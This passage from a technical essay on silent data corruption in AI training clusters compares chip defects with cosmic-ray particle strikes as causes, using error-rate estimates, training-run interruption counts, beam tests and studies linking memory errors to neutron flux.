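These results show what defects can do but not how common they are, because the researchers chose machines that had already failed a test. The sample can't include machines whose defects the tests miss. It is also very unlikely to include a machine whose only error came from a particle strike, since that machine would pass the next test. The researchers also trained each model entirely on one defective machine, which makes the effects easier to see than in a large run.

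### Telling a defect from a particle strike

Defects and particle strikes differ in several ways that engineers can in principle observe:

| | Defect | Particle strike |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The same chip, often the same part of it | Any chip, at random |
| Timing | Often depends on load, temperature, voltage or the numbers involved | Random, but more frequent at high altitude |
| Repeating the calculation | May give a wrong result again | Almost certainly gives the right result |
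| Later tests | May find the defect | Find a healthy chip |

A second silent error on the same chip is strong evidence of a defect, because at the rate suggested by Google's proton test, radiation would cause one in a given chip only about once every 1,000 years. If the 37 interruptions in Meta's later run had been spread at random across its roughly 4,000 servers, nearly all would have been on different servers. They came from only seven, so at least 31 were on servers that failed more than once, and radiation can't plausibly explain those.

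The reverse doesn't hold: an error that never comes back may still be due to a defect. The median defective accelerator in Google's study makes one error every 1,100 hours. If its errors are independent, a 24-hour test with the same kind of work has only about a 2% chance of catching one:

$$1 - e^{-24/1100} \approx 0.02$$

A 95% chance would take about 3,300 hours, or four and a half months. Bursts make the outcome even less predictable. Engineers can improve the odds by changing the load, voltage or temperature, but many defects still go undetected. Google sends fewer than one in ten of its defective chips back to the manufacturers for detailed analysis, and the manufacturers could not reproduce any fault in 36% of these. Some of those chips were probably healthy, because when several chips work together, Google can't always tell which one failed and may return the whole group.

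The pattern of wrong bits also doesn't establish whether radiation or a defect caused the corruption, because a single particle can produce several wrong bits when it hits shared logic. Tung and colleagues simulated faults in a GPU's logic gates for more than three million simulator hours and found that single-bit flips were a minority of the silent corruptions.

The search methods are also more likely to find defects than one-off errors. Ma and colleagues suggest using a spare copy of the model to repeat the work of a different machine at each step. With 1,000 machines to check in turn, this would eventually catch a machine that keeps making errors, but it would have only a one-in-1,000 chance of catching an error that happens once.

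Google's method of repeating suspicious steps can catch errors from both particle strikes and intermittent defects, because in either case the repeated step would give a different checksum on one chip. Google quickly removes such chips from the job, which protects the training run but means nobody sees whether they would have made another error there. *Gemini 2.5* doesn't report how many of these chips failed again in later tests. That number would help to separate the two causes, although a chip that passes might still have a rare defect.

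### How many errors radiation would cause

The fifth premise is that a radiation rate for one chip carries over to a fleet in which other causes are at work. The published figures allow a rough test. At the sea-level neutron flux, the cross-section that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues measured for silent corruption in a TPU gives about 100 FIT per chip, or 10⁻⁷ errors per hour. For a fleet the size of the one that trained Llama 3, this means

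$$16{,}384\ \text{chips} \times 54 \times 24\ \text{hours} \times 10^{-7}\ \text{errors per hour} \approx 2\ \text{errors}$$

This is an order-of-magnitude estimate. It uses protons in place of neutrons and a TPU in place of a GPU, and it leaves out alpha particles and the data centre's altitude. It doesn't show that radiation caused any of Meta's six interruptions.

The estimate also doesn't show that radiation caused a third of the six interruptions. Google counted wrong outputs in its proton test, whereas Meta counted corruptions that interrupted training. The fault-injection studies suggest that training usually recovers from an isolated error, so two radiation errors might have caused no interruptions. But if the GPUs were several times as sensitive as the TPU, and most errors stopped the job, radiation could have caused all six. It would help to know whether the six came from different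 machines, but Meta published only the total.

By the same calculation, radiation alone would cause one error every week or two in a fleet of about 30,000 to 60,000 chips. Google says only that it trained Gemini Ultra on a "large fleet", so radiation could conceivably have produced events at the rate Google expected. Meta's later run, which took 57 million GPU-hours, would have had about six radiation errors. At most six of the 37 interruptions could have been the only one on their server, so most of the radiation errors, if they occurred, may have gone unnoticed. The research clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied would have had about 15 radiation errors, which the health checks would probably have missed.

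We can make a similar estimate for defects. If 1,000 chips per million cause silent corruption, a fleet of 16,384 contains about 16 of them. At one error per 1,100 hours, they would produce about 19 errors in 54 days, nearly ten times the estimate for radiation. Averaged over the whole fleet, the rate is

$$0.001 \times 916{,}000 = 916\ \text{FIT per chip}$$

The true average could be much higher, because a few very bad chips would raise the mean without changing the median. The machines in Ma and colleagues' study suggest that such chips exist. The true average could also be lower, because operators remove many defective chips before an important training run.

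### The case for defects and the evidence for radiation

Most operators who have published on silent corruption consider chip defects the main cause. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* reports that its errors are repeatable, not transient, and far more frequent than models of radiation errors predict. Mitra and colleagues likewise find that defective chips cause errors at much higher rates than radiation does. In a post on AI hardware reliability, Meta (2025) puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for soft errors from cosmic rays.

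That last comparison depends heavily on the period it covers. At 100 FIT, about one chip in 1,100 would have a silent error from radiation in a year, which is close to the share of chips with defects. But a defective chip keeps making errors, and the median one would make about eight in a year of continuous work.

Operators' experience is also biased towards defects, because they mostly look for machines that fail repeatedly. The estimate of 916 FIT is less affected by this bias, and by that estimate defects still cause far more silent errors than radiation does. But operators can reduce the rate from defects by finding and replacing defective chips. This doesn't reduce the rate from radiation, because the new chips are just as exposed as the old ones. If tests removed nine out of ten defective chips, and those chips had the same average error rate as the ones missed, the rate from defects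 would fall to about 92 FIT. Radiation would then cause about half of the silent errors. No operator has published a measurement that shows whether this happens.

Beam tests are the best evidence that radiation contributes at all. They show that particles cause silent errors in working accelerators, and neutrons pass through every data centre. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that chips became less sensitive to particle strikes over several generations, but that this trend doesn't hold beyond 5 nanometres, so future accelerators may not keep getting safer on their own.

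Direct evidence from working computers is weaker and concerns memory rather than logic. In *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays*, Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues (2024) studied two systems in Barcelona. For one of them, the supercomputer MareNostrum 3, they compared two years of memory errors with readings from a neutron monitor elsewhere in Spain. The logs contained 4.5 million errors that ECC had corrected and 71 that it had not. They found no sign that cosmic rays influenced the errors. They then looked separately at transient errors, defined as errors that occurred only once in a cell, with no others in the same row or column. Radiation errors should be easiest to find in this group, but it showed no clear link either.

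The second system, Mont-Blanc, had no ECC. Its errors rose along with the neutron count from May to November 2015, but over the next three months the error rate fell by a factor of ten while the neutron count kept rising. The earlier correlation therefore does not prove that radiation caused the errors.

These results don't rule out a small contribution from radiation. The neutron flux at one site changes only moderately over two years, and a count of 71 errors varies by about 12% by chance. Large bursts of corrected errors, up to about 10,000 in an hour, could also hide a weak effect. An earlier study at Los Alamos also found no link between cosmic rays and uncorrected memory errors, and suggested that ECC repairs most of the errors radiation causes. This explanation doesn't apply to arithmetic units, which ECC doesn't protect.

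Comparing sites could reveal more than comparing periods, because the flux varies much more with altitude than over time. Boixaderas and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked higher memory error rates to altitude, and they call for repeating their own analysis at higher sites. According to *Hard Data on Soft Errors*, the cosmic-ray flux at 10,200 feet (3,100 metres) is about 13 times the flux at sea level. At that altitude, the estimate of 100 FIT for radiation would become 1,300 FIT, more than the 916 FIT estimated for defects.
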